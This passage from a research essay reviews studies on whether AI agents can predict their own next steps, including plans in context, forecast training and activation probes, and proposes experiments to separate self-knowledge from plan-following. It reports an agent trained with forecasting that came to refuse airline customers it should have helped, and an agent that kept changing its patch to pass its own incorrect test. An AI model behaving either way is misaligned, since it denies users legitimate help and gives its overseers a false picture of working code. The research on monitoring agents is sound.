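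*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage on a wider range of behaviour. An automated investigator first looked for odd behaviour in models' responses and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Each experiment yields a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour.

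The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 of these questions about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. They tested the models on more than 1,300 new questions about each target. For both targets, the model predicting itself did no better than the other model. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not trained on either target and read only the transcript, did about as well as the trained models.

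The table puts the two-model comparisons side by side. Scores for different studies are not comparable, because the tasks differ.

| Study | What the models predicted | Target | Self-trained | Outsider trained on the same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Property of a short answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Property of a short answer | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
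| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of editing a prompt | Qwen3-8B | No advantage | Matched the self-trained model |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of editing a prompt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No advantage | Matched the self-trained model |

Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used nearly the same pair of models. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, and note that *Looking Inward* did not find it in a test with hints. They also suggest that a model might need to learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from private information, which would take more examples when the behaviour is more varied.

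Self-simulation might explain some of the difference. In the hint task, part of the prediction is the answer the target would give without the hint. Qwen3-8B can find this by answering the question itself, whereas Llama may answer it differently. But self-simulation can't explain all of the difference, because Qwen3-8B was also better at predicting whether its answer would change at all (an F1 score of 87.0 against 70.5).

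Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that the advantage may belong to a family of similar models. They trained several models to describe what activates particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and the less closely related Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Experiments on step prediction should therefore include both a close relative of the agent and a model from another developer among the outsiders. If the relative predicts the agent's steps as well as the agent does, the agent's knowledge is not unique to it, though it may still be unavailable to most outsiders.

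Evidence from explanations is mixed too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps another model predict its behaviour. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful than explanations from different model families that had given the same answer, even when those came from stronger models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, that work used classification decisions about structured data. When they tested more varied behaviour, explanations from untrained models gave no benefit, and explanations from trained models misled the strongest predictors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own temperature setting no better than they predict other models' settings.

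Training an agent to predict its steps can also change how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the models partly described what they used to be like. *Looking Inward* reduced this problem by training the outsider on the behaviour of the already fine-tuned model. Karvonen and colleagues penalized changes in the model's ordinary responses, which kept its behaviour almost the same. The penalty didn't improve the predictions, but it would let an experimenter compare an agent's steps with forecasts from essentially the same agent.

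### An agent's prediction of its next tool call

The closest evidence about single steps comes from *Speculate While You Reason*, whose goal was to save time by running a tool call before the agent makes it. The researchers stopped an agent just before each call and asked for a prediction of that call, which counted as correct only if the tool's name and all its arguments matched exactly. The tasks were answering questions through searches and handling airline and retail customers.

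The agents were small models with 4 billion parameters, and the outsiders were smaller models from the same families. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, before any training.

| Agent | Smallest outsider | Larger outsider | Agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 18.6% (1.7 billion) | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.7% (0.8 billion) | 22.3% (2 billion) | 33.2% |

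Both agents predicted their next call better than the outsiders did, and the researchers conclude that the best ready-made predictor of an agent is often the agent itself. But each agent was also larger than its outsiders, and accuracy rose with size among the outsiders too. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate with each doubling in size, an outsider with 4 billion parameters would predict about 26% of Qwen3-4B's calls correctly and 29% of Qwen3.5-4B's. That trend would explain more than half of each agent's lead, though two outsiders per family are too few to establish it. The study needed an outsider at least as large as the agent to separate the effect of size from that of self-knowledge.

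The method also makes self-prediction unusually similar to acting. The researchers added a short, fixed passage of reasoning to the trace, ending with the statement that the next step is to make the tool call, and the model then wrote a call. In effect, the agent's prediction was the call it would have made without its usual reasoning. This kind of self-simulation doesn't require the agent to know anything about itself. The scores may be low partly because the usual reasoning would have changed some of the calls, and partly because the strict scoring counts a slightly reworded search as a miss.

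Training raised the agents' accuracy substantially without reducing their success on the tasks. Accuracy reached 44.1% for Qwen3-4B and 48.9% for Qwen3.5-4B after an initial round of examples, then 61.2% and 66.3% after reinforcement learning on their own traces. However, no outsider received the same training, so the gains can't show self-knowledge in the way that *Looking Inward* tried to. The training alternated between solving tasks and predicting calls, so it may also have made the agents' behaviour more predictable.

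Some of what the agents learned carried over to new tasks. After training on search questions, Qwen3-4B predicted its calls in the airline tasks with 45.6% accuracy, up from 35.6%, although its success on those tasks fell from 21.6% to 17.6%. The researchers think it had learned common patterns in tool calls, which an outsider could presumably learn too.

Even with a stronger outsider, this design would provide little evidence about predictions made before a task starts, because the agent sees the full history up to each call. To test the agent's knowledge of its own planning, an experimenter would ask both the agent and the outsider to predict the same call several steps earlier, using only the history up to that point.

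### Tasks with several working routes

An outsider can predict an agent's step well when the cue leaves only one sensible option. Prediction is hardest for an outsider when several unusual routes work and models differ in which they take. In the date-parser project, the cue rules out an edit in src/ but doesn't show whether this agent will repair the template or the generator program. A test of whether agents use the cue can reasonably group these two routes, but a test of self-knowledge should count them separately.

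Suppose agent A edits the template in 80% of runs and the generator in 20%, while agent B does the reverse. If an outsider knows the project but doesn't know either agent, and has no reason to favour either route, it can do no better than a 50–50 forecast. If agent A correctly forecasts its own 80–20 split, it gains an average of 0.28 bits per run over the outsider. If it always took the same route and knew this, it would gain 1 bit per run. Both figures are much smaller than the 3.6 bits an agent could gain over a generic predictor by using the cue, so a test of self-knowledge needs many more tasks or very consistent agents.

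The test works only if the agents differ from one another but each is fairly consistent from run to run. If both agents prefer the template, an outsider can predict that from general knowledge of AI agents. If each agent takes either route half the time, it can know nothing about its preference beyond the 50–50 split. The experimenter can find suitable tasks by running several models on each candidate task, but should then score the predictions on fresh runs. Otherwise, some tasks will be included only because the models happened to choose differently in the first few runs.

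The experimenter could look for candidates with fewer runs by comparing how models would continue the same traces. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses shared reference traces to estimate how much agents' behaviour differs without running every agent. Across 28 pairs of models, its step-level estimate was typically about 7.5 times the measured difference, and adding more traces didn't reduce the gap. The experimenter would therefore still need real runs to confirm that the models take different routes.

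Each agent should then predict its own route and the other's. The table shows three possible patterns of accuracy, with invented numbers.

| What the agents know | A predicts A | A predicts B | B predicts A | B predicts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own preference and has no view of the other's | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Each assumes that the other would do what it would do | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
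| A is better at predicting agents in general | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the first two rows, each agent has an advantage in predicting itself. An agent can get this advantage just by imagining itself doing the task, so a good score wouldn't show how it knew its preference. Agent A's success at predicting itself would look the same in all three rows, so the experimenter needs predictions in both directions to distinguish the third row from the first two.

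The outsider should also get to study the agent. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model did, and an analyst who reads agent A's earlier traces may soon notice that it prefers templates. A harder test would use an agent whose choice depends on the project. For example, agent A might edit the template when the bug affects one file but change the generator when it affects twenty. The analyst would have to work out this rule from past traces, while agent A would only have to consider the project as it normally does. If agent A still predicted its route better than a capable analyst with hundreds of its traces, neither general knowledge of AI agents nor the habits the analyst had found in those traces could explain its advantage.

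## Whether a stated plan reports the behaviour or brings it about

Suppose an agent says that its first edit will change the template, and the harness leaves this answer in the agent's context, the text the model reads before each action. If the agent then edits the template, it may have correctly predicted what it would have done anyway, or it may have followed the answer in its context. An agent that followed every plan in its context would make all its predictions come true, even if it had picked them at random.

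### Running the task with and without the prediction

An experimenter can separate these explanations by asking for the prediction in one session and running the task in others. This design is a proposal. If the bug report already contains the cue, it works as follows:

1. Collect a fresh copy's answers to the six questions, as for scoring, and close the session.
2. Reset the project and run the task in new sessions that contain neither the questions nor the answers (the *withheld* runs).
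3. Run the task again in sessions that begin with the questions and the agent's own answers (the *kept* runs).
4. Run it again with the same questions and a plausible but wrong plan in place of the agent's answers (the *wrong-plan* runs).

The withheld runs measure how accurate the prediction was. The acting copy never saw the prediction, so it can't have matched it by following it. This only works if nothing carries over between sessions, so the experimenter should switch off any memory the harness keeps and check that the agent hasn't saved its plan in a notes file. If the agent has to find the cue by reading files, the harness can copy the same record of that reading into every session.

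The kept runs contain both the questions and the answers, and either could change what the agent does. The wrong-plan runs contain the same questions with different answers, so comparing them with the kept runs isolates the effect of the plan itself.

The wrong plan should name a step the agent almost never takes by itself. In the atypical date-parser project, that could be changing the code that calls the parser so that it corrects the date afterwards, which sounds reasonable but fails because the tests check the parser directly. "Edit the parser in src/" is a poor choice because an agent might do that out of habit. The wrong plan should also look like the agent's own answer, with the same format, length and confidence, since an agent may treat its own words differently from someone else's.

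The table shows five possible patterns, with invented numbers, for an agent that was 90% sure it would edit the template first.

| Edits template first, withheld | Edits template first, kept | Takes the wrong step, wrong-plan | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5% | The prediction reports the behaviour |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The prediction is accurate, but the agent would have followed a false one too |
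| 30% | 90% | 90% | The plan brings about the behaviour |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | The plan helps the agent use the cue, but the agent rejects a plan that doesn't fit the project |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | The agent neither predicts its first edit nor follows its plan |

In the third and fourth rows, the agent did not know what it would do without the plan. An experimenter with only the kept runs might still conclude that the agent knew what it would do, because they would see 90% in the first four rows.

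Real differences may be smaller and harder to detect. Suppose the agent edits the template first in 14 of 20 withheld runs and 19 of 20 kept runs. If the plan had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The experimenter should therefore pool results from many matched pairs before deciding that the plan made a difference.

Separate sessions can show whether the agent knows what it tends to do, but not whether it forms a plan at the start of a run and sticks to it. If a supervisor always leaves the plan in the agent's context, runs that keep it there are a better guide to what that supervisor will see.

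### Plans written by the harness

Two recent studies left a plan in the agent's context and measured how closely the agent followed it. In *From Plan to Action*, the plan came from the harness. Liu and colleagues told agents running on four models to fix each bug in four phases:

- Navigation is finding and reading the relevant files.
- Reproduction is writing a new test that fails because of the bug.
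- Patch is editing the code.
- Validation is running new tests on the edited code.

A program assigned each action in a trace to a phase, and it agreed almost perfectly with two researchers who labelled 320 actions by hand. The researchers then calculated three scores for a plan with m phases:

phases = planned phases that occur / m

order = largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order / m

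fidelity = m / (m + unplanned kinds of action that occur)

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. In one example, an agent tries to reproduce the bug before it has looked through the code. Navigation first occurs at position 5 in the trace, reproduction at 1, patch at 8 and validation at 10. Three of the four phases are in order, so the order score is 3/4, and if there are no unplanned actions the overall score is 0.91. An agent that only navigates and patches gets 2/4 for both phases and order, and an overall score of 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both the phase score and the order score, so an agent can get a low order score without doing anything in the wrong order.

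When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, each model followed its own routine. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, usually went through all four phases in the standard order. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often left out reproduction, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from navigation to patch. So if Devstral-small followed the plan when it was in context, that would be weak evidence that the plan caused its behaviour. It would be equally weak evidence that the model can predict its own steps, because a generic predictor would have named the same four phases.

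All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but large for DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least closely. A plan can therefore affect an agent's results even if the agent doesn't carry it out.

The plan sometimes did harm. GPT-5 mini failed to fix 34 bugs with the plan that it fixed without it. Most of these differences were probably luck, since only 4 remained when the researchers restricted the count to bugs with consistent results across repeated runs. Across all four models, the same restriction cut the total from 96 to 31. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent with the plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, though the researchers note that it may have remembered the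 fix from training.

### Plans that conflict with a model's routine

This study's altered plans are its nearest equivalent to wrong-plan runs. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway, but less consistently than with no plan, so the plan only partly overrode their usual routine.

When another plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. On the bugs it fixed, it scored 0.99 for phases and 0.75 for order, which is what an agent gets for completing all four phases with one out of place. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patch, as the plan required, but it mostly did that without a plan too. An experimenter who saw only the runs with the plan would wrongly conclude that the plan caused this behaviour.

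There is better evidence that plans can steer an agent. When the plan included running the project's existing tests at the start and the end, GPT-5 mini consistently ran them as its first step, which its usual routine doesn't explain. Repeating the standard plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely and raised the success rates of all four models. The effect of a stated plan may therefore fade as the trace grows. If so, following the plan would inflate the accuracy of predictions about early steps more than late ones.

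Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. Part of their evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, but its results are hard to interpret because it often failed to write valid tool calls. This happened in 349 runs with the plan that left out reproduction, and in 413 runs with a plan that only added a summary at the end. These failures lower its scores for following the plan, regardless of what it might have done if its calls had been valid.

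The study's phases also don't distinguish a template edit from an edit in src/, and none of the plans named a wrong file. An agent that ignores an instruction to postpone its tests might still follow a plan that names the wrong file, because it has a strong habit about when to test but not about where to look for the bug.

### Plans written by the agent

Oota and colleagues tested each model on the same tasks without a plan and with a plan it had written in its context. In another condition, the model chose one of four kinds of plan, such as a fixed list of steps or a set of subgoals, and software made the agent follow it.

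The table shows how often agents carried out their whole plan in order when nothing enforced it, and how often they succeeded with and without a plan. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Followed own plan | Success, no plan | Success, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
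| Mind2Web (websites) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4 | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 31.8 | 30.4 |

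Having a plan raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, with an average gain of less than one percentage point. In ten of the twelve, the agents followed their whole plan less than half the time. This makes it unlikely that the plans fully determined what the agents did, but the plans may still have influenced individual steps, since a single missed step means the whole plan counts as not followed.

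Even the runs that matched a plan don't show that the agent followed it, because Oota and colleagues did not check how often an agent would have matched its plan without seeing it. They could check this roughly with runs they already have, by comparing each model's no-plan runs with the plans it wrote for the same tasks. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash's no-plan runs on WebArena matched its plans 60% of the time, for example, seeing the plan would account for only about 8 points of its 67.9% match rate.

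In the enforced condition, the software guarantees the order of the steps, so the researchers did not test the order. An agent in such a harness could write down almost any order and be right, though it might not finish the plan. With a fixed list of steps, agents completed the whole plan in 54.0% to 72.9% of the household tasks before reaching the action limit. With a list they could revise after each step, they completed every plan, but a list that changes during the work isn't an advance prediction.

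Enforcing the plan often improved the results. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 48.0% with an unenforced plan to 91.8% with the best kind of enforced plan. That kind tries several candidate plans and picks the most promising result, so part of the gain comes from extra attempts. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, it succeeded 72.1% of the time. A supervisor might reasonably prefer an agent that has to follow its plan, but the agent's predictions of its own steps would then be accurate because the harness enforces the plan.

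### Training one model to act and to forecast

Training can also tie an agent's actions to its predictions, even when there is no plan in the context. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CoPE, which adds a forecasting exercise to GRPO reinforcement learning to train a single model both to act and to list its next actions.

The model attempts each task eight times, and CoPE keeps the successful attempts. At each point in these attempts, it shows the model everything that has happened so far and an instruction to forecast, then trains it to write the actions that came next. The loss is

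L_forecast(θ) = −E⁺[Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ | hₜ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, hₜ is the history at step t, and aₜ to aₜ₊ₖ are the next action and the k actions after it. E⁺ is an average over successful attempts. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the actions that followed. The researchers settled on k = 2, so the model forecasts three actions at a time. The total loss is

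L = L_GRPO + 0.01 × L_forecast

After training, the agent acts one step at a time without writing any forecasts. The table compares its success rates with those of the same model trained with GRPO alone.

| Benchmark | GRPO | CoPE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 41.7% | 55.4% |
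| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 18.7% | 22.5% |
| tau2-bench telecom | 38.8% | 40.6% |
| tau2-bench retail | 17.5% | 29.4% |
| tau2-bench airline | 26.2% | 16.2% |

CoPE did better everywhere except on the airline tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the airline result to the agent learning to forecast refusals and then refusing customers it should have helped. In 38% of the airline tasks, the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent can succeed by refusing the customer's request. Early in training, the agent succeeded on 52% of these tasks but on only 8.9% of those that required a change. If training used all the tasks equally often, about 78% of its early successes would have come from tasks where refusing was enough. The explanation is plausible, but the airline test has only 20 tasks with four attempts each, so the drop amounts to 8 fewer successes in 80 attempts.

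These results measure task success, not how often the forecasts came true, so they don't show whether CoPE makes an agent better at predicting its own steps.

### Forecasts that come true because the agent changes

Because CoPE uses only successful attempts, the ideal forecast is not what the agent usually does but what it does when it succeeds:

ideal forecast ∝ P(actions | history) × P(success | history, actions)

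Suppose an agent edits the template first in 40% of its runs and succeeds in 90% of those. In the other 60%, it edits src/ first and succeeds only 10% of the time. Of every 100 runs, 36 succeed after a template-first edit and 6 after a src/-first edit. The ideal forecast therefore puts the probability of editing the template first at 36/42, or 86%, which is far too high as a prediction of the current agent, since it does so in only 40% of its runs.

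The same weights produce the forecasts and the actions, and GRPO also reinforces whatever the agent did in its successful runs. If training raises the rate of template edits to 86%, the old forecast becomes accurate because the agent has changed to match it. By then, the ideal forecast has shifted to 98%. In a harmful version of this process, the airline agent may have come to refuse more often because it learned to expect refusals.

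An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the idea that learning to forecast changes how the agent acts. They trained a separate forecaster on a GRPO agent's traces, so that learning to forecast couldn't alter the agent itself. The agent then proposed eight actions at each step, and the forecaster helped choose among them. After 150 training steps, this raised the agent's success rate on ScienceWorld from 62.5% to 70.0%. The same procedure did not help an agent trained with CoPE, which scored 73.5% without the forecasts and 73.0% with them. The researchers conclude that the CoPE agent had already learned the information that the forecasts provided.

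Experimenters can't detect this problem by running the prediction and the task in separate sessions. The link between prediction and action is in the weights, so it remains even if the acting copy has never seen the prediction. The experimenter has to compare the agent before and after training, as with an agent trained on its own behavioural record.

Suppose an agent's forecasts of its first edit are right 50% of the time before training and 85% after. The experimenter can run the same generic predictor as before on the trained agent's runs. If the predictor's accuracy has risen by a similar amount, the agent has probably become more predictable rather than better at predicting itself. A stricter test would freeze the acting model and train only a separate copy to forecast its steps. Any improvement would then have to come from better prediction, since the acting model's behaviour couldn't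 change.

### Probes for information about later edits

Researchers can also look for signs of a plan inside a model without asking it anything, which leaves nothing in the context for the agent to follow. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, did this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Silva and colleagues used a simple kind:

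P(fact is true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is a list of 2,048 activations from one layer of the model at one point in the trace, and w and b are the values that training adjusts. The facts were whether the code parses, whether it passes all its tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass. The researchers collected 22,714 traces from two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, and tested the probes on tasks they were not trained on.

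They then trained probes to predict the state of the code several steps later from the current activations. The table shows approximate AUCs for predicting whether Laguna-XS.2's code would pass all its tests. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random passing case than to a random failing one, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
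| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that agents anticipate the results of their edits up to about 25 steps ahead. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored about 0.50, so the activations contain some information about later results. But the probes predict whether the code will pass its tests, not which file the agent will edit, and a probe can predict success without detecting a plan.

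Task difficulty is one possible reason a probe can predict an agent's success from its activations. If the activations reflect that a bug looks easy, the probe can predict that the tests will pass 25 steps later even if the agent hasn't thought about how to fix it. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out. A better control would predict success from the bug report alone, or compare several runs of the same task that ended differently.

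A probe can also appear to predict a future label when it is only detecting the current one. Each version of the code keeps its label until the next edit, and a typical trace has 52 steps but only two edits, so the code 10 steps from now may well be the code the agent has already written. Scoring the probe only where a later edit changes the label would remove this advantage.

Even if a probe found information about a coming edit, the agent might not use that information. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a causal test would alter the activations in the direction the probe has found, then check whether the agent's edits change. The wrong-plan runs are a similar test, but they change the model's context instead of its activations.

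For the date parser, an experimenter could train a probe to predict whether the first edit will change the template or src/. On a matched pair, the probe might succeed just by detecting the comment about the generator. Decoys would help, but a better test would use many runs of one project in which the agent sometimes edits the template first and sometimes src/. If the probe could tell these runs apart before the agent had written anything about its choice, it would be detecting more than the project's contents. The experimenter could then shift the activations towards "src/" in runs where the probe predicts a template edit. If the agent edited src/ instead and otherwise worked normally, it probably uses that information to choose its edit.
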